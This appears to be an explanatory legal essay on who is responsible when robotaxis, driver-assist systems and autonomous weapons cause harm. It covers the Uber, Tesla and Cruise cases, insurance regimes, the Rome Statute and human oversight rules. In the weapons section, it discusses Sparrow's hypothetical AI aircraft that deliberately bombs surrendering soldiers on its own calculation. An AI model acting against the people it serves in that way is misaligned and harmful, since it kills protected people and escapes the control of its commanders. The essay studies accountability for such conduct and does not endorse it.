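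Prosecutors could also charge the people who wrote the software. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in a book on criminal law and robots, describes the Tempe case as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible and overlook developers. It proposes holding programmers responsible for foreseeable risks that fell within their duties. A pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block was certainly foreseeable. But the braking pause looks like a company's compromise between false alarms and missed hazards, and a court might struggle to attribute it to one programmer. The chapter acknowledges that "programmer" is a simplification, because many people contribute to such a system.

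Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement and closed its Arizona testing program soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no civil court examined the company's decisions either. The NTSB's findings could not have decided such a case, because the board does not assign legal fault and federal law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

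Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect an automated system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", despite having had little control.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also not fixed a known problem with clogged filters. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but thinks that attention to their mistakes hid other people's.

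The Tempe crash fits the part of this idea about who takes the blame. Vasquez was the only person charged, while Uber lost business and reached a settlement but did not get a criminal record. Similarly, after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, in what was believed to be the first felony case of its kind.

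The part about limited control fits Vasquez less well. She had a clear view of Herzberg and could have braked at any time. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas Vasquez was not watching the road. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but that explains only part of it. The programme began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply drifted after a long, dull drive.

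Vasquez's defenders can reply that Uber gave her a job that people do badly. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and research on vigilance suggests that almost anyone's attention would suffer. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect any person to respond instantly in her situation. This is a strong argument for blaming Uber as well, but a weak one for excusing Vasquez, who would probably have had at least two seconds to react if she had been looking. The crumple zone idea would fit a more attentive driver much better, such as one who saw Herzberg, expected the car to brake and realised a second too late that it wouldn't.

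The car's level of automation doesn't settle who is liable. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, considers it in theory a Level 2 vehicle whose driver treated it as Level 3, while the Arizona article classifies it as Level 3. Under SAE International's rules, it was arguably a Level 4 prototype. Regardless of the level, Uber instructed the driver to watch the road with her hands over the wheel.

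### A jury divides the fault in Florida

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the blame, which a criminal court cannot do. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was responsible for watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

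McGee settled with the victims, and the case against Tesla went to trial. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's analysis, puts Tesla's total at $243 million.

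McGee and Vasquez made much the same mistake, as both were distracted by a phone while software drove. Jurors put most of the blame on McGee but still made Tesla pay for the design that let him do it. The criminal case in Tempe was against Vasquez alone, so the court could not transfer part of her guilt to Uber. The cases also differ because McGee was a customer and Vasquez an employee. Employers are usually liable for harm caused by their employees' carelessness, so Herzberg's family could probably have won compensation from Uber without proving that anything was wrong with the car.

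The Florida verdict may not last, because Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. Judge Beth Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). On 9 July 2026 several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for business interests. Business groups object that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August.

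Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's own share is about $129 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $172 million. Three times the victims' whole loss is about $387 million, so the $200 million in punitive damages would stand.

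### What Cruise left out

Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be watching from the driver's seat, so neither car was fully driverless. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. The other driver fled. Pulling over is normally safe, but a person at the wheel would probably have got out to look first.

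Cruise's dealings with regulators did it more legal damage than the crash. California's DMV complained that staff had shown it video of the first impact but not the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive the DMV.

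The penalties came from several authorities:

- In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.
- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.

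The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all concern what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. The suspension probably cost far more than either. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The federal case also suggests why prosecutors found it easier to pursue Cruise than Uber. A false report is a single document, submitted on a particular day, that anyone can compare with the video, whereas a poor safety culture results from many decisions, and the people who made them may each have had a plausible excuse.

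### Who pays instead of the driver

Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict, and the outcome is still open because Tesla has appealed. Britain and Germany try to spare victims this delay and uncertainty by making someone pay before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer directly liable to the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible.

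When the main provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, a user-in-charge will generally be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but not for ignoring a demand to take over. The company that vouches for the vehicle and the licensed operator of a driverless service can be fined or lose their authorisation. They also commit a crime if they give the government false safety information or withhold important information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A senior manager named by the company as responsible for the information can also be guilty. That risk of prosecution would have given an executive in Cruise's position a personal reason to disclose the dragging.

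In Germany the *keeper* pays, the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. Keepers have long been liable for accidents even when they are not at fault, unless something like a natural disaster caused the accident, and they must carry insurance. For driverless vehicles, lawmakers doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million and required the insurance to cover the technical supervisor as well. A driver normally has to disprove fault, but a technical supervisor is not a driver, so a victim who sues the supervisor personally must prove carelessness. Few victims would sue the supervisor, because the keeper's insurer has to pay anyway.

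California has changed much less. Its rules make the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that a driverless car obeys traffic law, and require the manufacturer to have at least $5 million of insurance or equivalent funds. But a victim who wants compensation must still negotiate or sue, and show that the company was careless or the car defective. Proving a software defect can be very expensive. A successful claimant in California can also ask for punitive damages, which British and German insurers would not pay under these schemes.

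If an insurer pays the victim first but never recovers the money from the manufacturer, everyone's premiums cover the cost of bad software and the manufacturer has less reason to fix it. To recover the money, insurers need the manufacturer's data almost as much as victims do in California.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A robotaxi sold in November 2026 will remain under the old 1985 rules.

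The new directive states that software, including AI, is a product, which the old one left unclear. Manufacturers could previously argue that a product had been safe when it left the factory. Now they can also be liable for a defect that appears later if the cause was within their control, such as a faulty update or the failure to supply a security update. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe.

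The rules on evidence may matter most for automated cars. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise. A court can make a similar presumption when a defect is at least likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

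The directive is less clear about a remote assistant's mistake. It covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A car that cannot continue without an answer from a remote assistant arguably depends on such a service. But a company could argue that a tired employee's wrong answer is ordinary carelessness and not a product defect, and no court has decided the question.

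### A wrong answer and an injured child

Suppose an empty robotaxi stops near a school because a crossing guard is standing in the road. It sends a remote assistant a query about whether the guard is signalling traffic to stop. The assistant looks at a dim picture and answers no, much as an agent in Michigan did when asked about the school bus in Austin. The car moves off and breaks the leg of a seven-year-old who steps out from behind a parked van. The table assumes that Britain's 2024 Act is fully in force and that the German assistant is a qualified technical supervisor who approved the manoeuvre.

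| | Who pays the child | Who could face prosecution | Who could face a fine or lose a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer | Probably nobody, for one careless answer | The licensed operator; also the company behind the self-driving system if its design was at fault |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The supervisor, for negligent bodily injury; possibly a manager | The keeper or manufacturer |
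| California | The manufacturer or service company, after a settlement or lawsuit | Nobody, unless the carelessness was extreme | The manufacturer or service company |

In Britain the insurer pays because the car was still driving itself. Prosecution is unlikely because the offences of careless and dangerous driving apply to drivers, and English law has no general crime of injuring someone through carelessness. If the child had died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter but would have to prove gross negligence. The regulator would be more interested in the operator, and might ask how many questions the assistant had answered that hour and whether other staff had made the same mistake.

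German law is hardest on the individual. Negligent bodily injury is a crime there even if the offender wasn't driving, so a supervisor who carelessly approved a dangerous manoeuvre could be convicted. The employer could face only administrative fines, because Germany doesn't prosecute companies. A supervisor who had a poor picture and a few seconds to judge it might therefore become a moral crumple zone in a way that Vasquez did not. The child's compensation is safer, because a German court would not reduce it on the grounds that the child ran out without looking. Children under ten are not responsible for accidental harm in motor traffic.

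In California, the family would probably claim that the assistant was careless, that the employer is liable for its staff, and that a car that acts on a single unchecked answer near a school is defectively designed. The company might prefer to settle before a jury saw the video. The DMV could also restrict the company's fleet, and the utilities commission could fine the company. Neither agency would be likely to penalize the assistant, who needs no DMV permit.

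If the assistant is abroad, the child's compensation changes little, because the British insurer, the German keeper and the Californian company are all within reach of local courts. The main complication would be in California, where a company that hired its assistants through a foreign contractor might argue that the mistake was the contractor's. The family could answer that the company chose the contractor and decided how the car would use the assistant's reply.

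An assistant who works abroad is much harder to prosecute. German courts can try someone abroad for an injury that happens in Germany, but the police would need another government's help to question the assistant, and few governments would extradite someone over an injury such as a broken leg. A regulator can still punish the company. If the assistant lacked the qualifications that German law requires, the company's breach would be easier to prove than the assistant's carelessness.

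Wherever the assistant works, fault depends largely on the picture the company sent. If it clearly showed the guard's raised sign, the assistant was careless. If the sign was too blurred to make out, the company was wrong to send the question with that picture. The company holds the recording, and after the Cruise case an investigator would want the original file.

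## Who can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Civilians injured by an autonomous weapon have much weaker claims to compensation than people injured by a robotaxi, and prosecutors may struggle to convict anyone.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had chosen a type of target rather than a particular victim.

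If the petrol station served only civilians, its tanks were not a lawful target, and a prosecutor could still charge the operators with attacking them on purpose. But if the station was fuelling army vehicles, the three deaths may have been an accident for which nobody is criminally liable.

### Why might nobody be to blame?

Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described it for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar idea to argue against autonomous weapons. Put together, the argument is:

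1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon can kill in ways that its programmers and commander neither controlled nor could have foreseen.
3. It makes no sense to blame the weapon, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
4. For some killings, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.
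5. Armies may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for the people they kill.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias, who was not writing about weapons, imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, who had too little control. Matthias then supposed that the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, and again falls into a hole. This time the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle's route depended on data it collected after landing. Matthias thought society was unlikely to give up such machines, so it would face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

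Sparrow imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine what the aircraft did. He sees a similar problem with child soldiers, who can choose whom to kill but are too young to be held responsible.

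Nothing like that aircraft is in service, and Sparrow accepted that the weapons of his time resembled long-range artillery. A commander who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. The same seems true of a commander who launches a drone that mistakes one vehicle for another. Engineers can freeze a drone's software before launch so that it learns nothing in flight, although it may still respond unpredictably to a scene they never tested. With present weapons, then, there is often someone it is morally fair to blame. It is harder to convict that person of a war crime, which requires more than a bad decision.

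### What prosecutors have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who knows only that civilians might die does not seem to meet this definition.

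Criminal law in many countries also punishes lesser degrees of fault, including recklessness (consciously disregarding a substantial risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed). A driver whose negligence kills a pedestrian can go to prison.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 as excluding recklessness. It cites the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in which the court declined to extend guilt to people who foresee a risk and accept it. But *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* notes that lawyers still debate whether recklessness could be enough for the International Criminal Court. It adds that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for indiscriminate attacks, though under a different treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Negligence is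 not enough under either treaty, so a soldier may not be guilty of a war crime for the kind of carelessness that sends a driver to prison.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Prosecutors can also pursue commanders for crimes they did not order. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes. The commander is guilty if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress them. A colonel who hears that his soldiers are shooting prisoners and does nothing can be convicted under this rule.

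Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly. The rule requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so if it kills civilians, it has committed no crime that its commander could be held responsible for failing to prevent.

Even if a court overlooked this, Human Rights Watch sees three more obstacles to holding a commander responsible. The commander may not know what the weapon is about to attack. Nobody can punish a machine, so the commander's only remaining duty is to prevent the unlawful attack, which may be impossible if the weapon acts too quickly or its communication link fails. For the same reasons, the commander may lack effective control over the weapon.

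Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, doubt that the words "should have known" solve the problem of knowledge. They discuss the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, in which the appeals judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility. The judges required that information putting the commander on notice of crimes had actually been available to him. Article 28 is broader than the rule in that case, but a weapon that acts at machine speed may give no warning before it kills.

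Human Rights Watch also asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It probably should, because copies of the same software are likely to repeat a mistake. A commander who kept using a weapon after its first serious error would find it harder to claim not to have known the risk, though a court would still have to find an underlying crime.

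Treating the weapon as equipment instead of a subordinate avoids the question of its state of mind, but the court must then find a human subordinate who committed a crime. If an operator deliberately set a drone to hunt civilians and the commander let it happen, both could be guilty under the ordinary rules. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be held responsible under Article 28.

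### A munition strikes an ambulance

Suppose a captain orders the launch of a loitering munition to destroy lorry-mounted rocket launchers along six kilometres of road. A sergeant enters these limits and launches it, and the enemy jams its communications link. Twelve minutes later the munition mistakes an ambulance for a launcher and dives, killing the driver and two patients. The law of war specially protects ambulances, and this one is carrying only patients. Everyone involved expected the munition to work.

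To convict the operator, a sergeant, of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to hit the ambulance or knew that the munition would hit it. This is close to impossible because he could not see the ambulance.

If the link had held, the sergeant might have seen the ambulance on his screen and done nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes research on this problem, using the example of a weapon set to attack a tank that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Whether failing to stop the weapon is a crime may depend on the treaty. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), failing to act can apparently be a crime only if the law defines that crime by its result. Additional Protocol I does so, because it requires death or serious injury. The Rome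 Statute instead prohibits directing an attack, and the sergeant had launched the munition innocently, before the ambulance appeared.

As commander, the captain chose the road, the time limit and the type of target, so she had more control than the sergeant. A war crimes prosecutor would still have to show that she meant to attack protected people or objects, or knew the munition would do so.

Careless planning by the commander would be easier to prove. If the road led to a hospital and she never looked at a map, she failed in her duty to take precautions. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that a commander can violate the law of war without committing a war crime as the International Criminal Court defines it. Her own army could discipline her or try her for neglect of duty, but it might prefer to blame the jamming.

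**The programmer** may have made the decisive error years earlier, while training the munition to recognise launchers. A prosecutor would first have to show that the programmer's work caused the strike. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* lists other possible causes, including training images that someone else mislabelled, enemy interference with the munition's sensors, and unforeseeable changes in the enemy's tactics. The programming must also be connected with an armed conflict, which is easier to show if the programmer updated the software during the war.

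The larger obstacle to holding the programmer responsible is state of mind. A programmer who forgot to test the software on ambulances was at most negligent. One who knew that it confused ambulances with launchers and released it without warning the army was probably reckless, which might be enough under Additional Protocol I. If the programmer warned the army, much of the responsibility moves to whoever decided to use the munition.

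International criminal courts generally try only human beings, so the manufacturer could not be a defendant there. The victims' families could sue it in a national court, but would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A wrong strike does not prove a defect, because the software may have worked as designed in a situation nobody had planned for.

In the United States, victims might not be able to sue the weapon's manufacturer. Human Rights Watch explains that military contractors are immune from such lawsuits if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. They are also immune from civil claims over acts in wartime. The philosopher Peter Asaro, interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, says the military could sue the supplier of a bad product, but a wrongly targeted victim has "no real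 legal recourse".

Responsibility is easiest to establish for **the state**. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army. As Malik and colleagues point out, the state is therefore responsible whether a captain or a computer chose the target.

The ambulance crew's government would still have to show that the attack broke the law of war, since an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not break it. Getting a court to hear the case is often harder. Human Rights Watch notes that the US military is immune from lawsuits over its policy decisions, its combat activities in wartime and its acts in foreign countries. Courts in other countries usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armies do, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction.

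A state could also distance itself from the attack by giving the munition to a militia. The militia is not an organ of the state, so a claimant would have to prove that the state had effective control of the operation. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, did not amount to effective control.

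### If the commander knew about a 5% error rate

Suppose the captain had read test results showing that the munition had a misidentification rate of 5%. The risk she knowingly took depends on what the 5% refers to.

A 5% error rate might mean that one strike in 20 hits the wrong thing. It might instead mean that the software mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for launchers, in which case the danger depends on how many civilian vehicles are on the road. If 100 vehicles use the road and five are launchers, the munition would on average classify 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 civilian vehicles as targets. Even if it recognised every launcher, 4.75 / 9.75, or about 49%, of the vehicles it classified as targets would be civilian. The same munition would make no such mistakes on a desert road with no civilian traffic.

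The table applies different mental standards to a single launch.

| What the prosecutor must prove | If 5% of strikes go wrong | If about 49% go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She meant to hit something protected | Not proved by the figure | Not proved by the figure, though a court might infer it from other evidence |
| She knew that it would happen | No | Probably not |
| She was reckless | Arguable; depends on the precautions and the alternatives | Very likely |
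| She was negligent | Depends on the precautions and the alternatives | Yes, but this is not enough for a war crime |

The 5% case is weak even where recklessness is enough, because taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is substantial. The Blaškić appeals judges wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

The 49% case offers another route to holding someone responsible. A weapon that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians is indiscriminate, and courts have treated indiscriminate attacks as a form of attacking civilians. But nobody has settled what error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether it should be 50% or 70%, and finds no agreement among states.

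Over a long campaign, the captain can be almost certain that some strike will go wrong, even if each one is unlikely to. If she launches 100 munitions and each strike has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. She could hardly deny knowing that this would happen in the ordinary course of events. However, Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads Article 30 as requiring intent tied to a specific attack, and the captain did not know which of the 100 would go wrong. This reading is reasonable because any general who orders thousands of airstrikes can be almost certain that some will kill civilians by mistake. If that knowledge were enough, ordering a long air campaign could make almost any general a war criminal.

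Intent can be easier to prove with a cruder weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before his article. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A commander who used such a swarm where he knew civilians were living would know it would kill them. The legal gap is wider for a weapon that usually avoids civilians, because each mistake is unexpected.

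### Do the replies close the gap?

Human Rights Watch concluded from these obstacles that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. One reply is that the people who decide to use a weapon are responsible for what it does. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) supports this reply with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and made them fight, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Likewise, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon that is not fit for the task is to blame for the deaths it causes, however independently it behaves.

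This reply closes most of the moral gap for weapons that are not fit for use. For reliable weapons, Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains. Engineers design a bridge to withstand floods up to a certain size, and if an extraordinary flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. Similarly, an autonomous weapon could be as reliable as morality requires and still occasionally kill a civilian. They argue that this is acceptable only if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk is as low as is technically feasible.

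Suppose human crews would hit something protected in 8% of similar strikes, the captain's munition went wrong in 5%, and nobody could build better software. The captain might then be blameless for hitting the ambulance. But Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Without them, an army can easily claim that its weapon is safer than soldiers, and outsiders cannot check.

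Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose another way to make someone answerable. Under their "blank check" arrangement, a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would partly answer Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because a general who volunteers has less reason to object than a captain who had no choice. It would also keep the operator from being blamed as a moral crumple zone. But a criminal court could not convict the general on the promise alone, because prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

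The UN drafts also state that responsibility cannot pass from humans to machines. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes an April 2026 summary in which the chair of the talks asks states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command. A clear chain of command would help investigators establish who approved a launch, but it would not show that this person intended the deaths. Asaro also thinks commanders feel less responsible for weapons they cannot predict. That is plausible, but he gave no experimental evidence for it.

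Allowing convictions for recklessness would close part of the gap in criminal responsibility. It would cover the captain who knew that half the munition's targets on that road would be civilian and the programmer who hid a known fault, but not people who were unaware of the risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises another article by Bo, warns that even lower standards of intent would not be met in most situations, partly because working with automated systems changes how people perceive what is happening. An operator who trusts the software too readily may never consciously consider that it could be wrong, so automation bias could serve as a defence.

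The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem. As Bo describes his argument, a soldier who genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime, so a responsibility gap already exists with human soldiers, and autonomous weapons are a special problem only if they widen it. Heller expects them to narrow it because he thinks they will misidentify fewer targets.

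Heller's comparison is persuasive for the ambulance, because a conviction would have been no more likely if a human gunner had made the same honest mistake. It is less persuasive for Sparrow's aircraft, which killed surrendering soldiers on purpose, because a human pilot who did that could stand trial. Investigators can also question a gunner about what he saw, and may discover that he was lying, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts off a drone, it can be impossible to verify what it detected or targeted, even after the strike.

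Bo accepts that the law of war already leaves many deaths unpunished, but she does not think this is inevitable. She blames a legal framework aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a habit of calling systemic failures "mistakes". In a conventional airstrike, the analyst can blame the commander's demands, and the commander can blame the analyst's intelligence. AI adds programmers, data labellers and testers, so there are more people to blame and the cause is harder to trace. As of May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system, so it is hard to know how courts would handle these cases. Her argument is a good reason to reform the law on all civilian deaths, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are worse than human soldiers.

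The last reply, from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, is that states should be liable for "war torts", meaning civil wrongs in war for which victims can claim compensation. The state that launched the munition would owe the families compensation even if every individual was innocent, so nobody would have to prove intent. This could close the gap in compensation if states agreed to pay and set up a body to hear claims.

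Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither punishes anyone nor deters future harm. It is right about punishment, and some families would want a trial more than a payment. But compensation might deter some harm. A state that had to pay for every ambulance its weapons mistakenly hit would have a financial reason to buy better software and use the weapons on emptier roads, though the payments might be tiny compared with the cost of a war.

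A scheme that held only states liable might also give manufacturers little reason to improve their weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable as well, and criticises the UN expert group's September report for assigning them no responsibility.

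## What can regulators require when operators cannot intervene in time, and how can they check it?

Lawmakers worried about an automated system often require a person to check it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that do this for software used by bodies such as courts, police forces and welfare offices. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concluded that most research gives little reason to think people can do the checking these rules rely on.

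Police in London, for instance, believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges were more willing to overrule risk-scoring software, but often did so to jail people it had recommended for release. Explaining the software's answers did not help people use them better, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

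Green also argues that an overseer can make a bad system easier to adopt. Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors, leaving 30. If having a reviewer reassures officials enough that they accept cheaper software that gets 80 wrong, 48 errors remain after review, almost as many as the better software would produce without a reviewer. If the reviewer is also rushed and catches only 20%, 64 of the 80 errors remain.

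The overseer is also convenient to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the detectives, because they had chosen to use the system.

None of this evidence comes from vehicles or weapons, and the comparison is imperfect. A judge usually has longer to think than a drone operator. But a judge must guess whether a defendant will commit another crime, which is often harder than what a remote assistant must decide, such as whether a bus has its red lights flashing.

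### Why keep a human veto?

Green does not want to remove human overseers. Some do catch mistakes, as staff using a child-welfare screening tool did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In the example above, even a mediocre reviewer prevents 20 wrong strikes, as long as nobody lowers the standard for the software because a person is reviewing it.

In JURIST, the legal scholar Elliot Winter argues that people should supervise an autonomous weapon throughout its use and be able to intervene. His main reason is that software might learn a bias, such as treating every man of military age as a fighter. Green's evidence weakens this argument, because people have biases too. American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

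A better reason for a veto is that people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The veto's usefulness then depends on what happens when a person uses it wrongly. Someone who can only stop a robotaxi may cause a traffic jam but seldom a serious crash. In Austin the remote agent did something riskier, giving an answer that let a car move after it had already stopped for a school bus. A regulator could let any one person stop a vehicle but require a second check before it moves past a bus or an ambulance. The same approach would suit an attack on a building, where a mistaken veto usually only causes a delay, but not a ship's defensive gun, where it could get the crew killed.

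### What the EU's oversight rule requires

The European Union's AI Act is a general law on AI, with stricter duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that assesses whether people can repay a loan. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
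- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

This is more specific than most of the rules Green surveyed, but it has a similar weakness. It requires developers to make oversight possible, not to show that it works. A company could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias even if its customers' staff hardly ever caught an error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A duty to make people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce.

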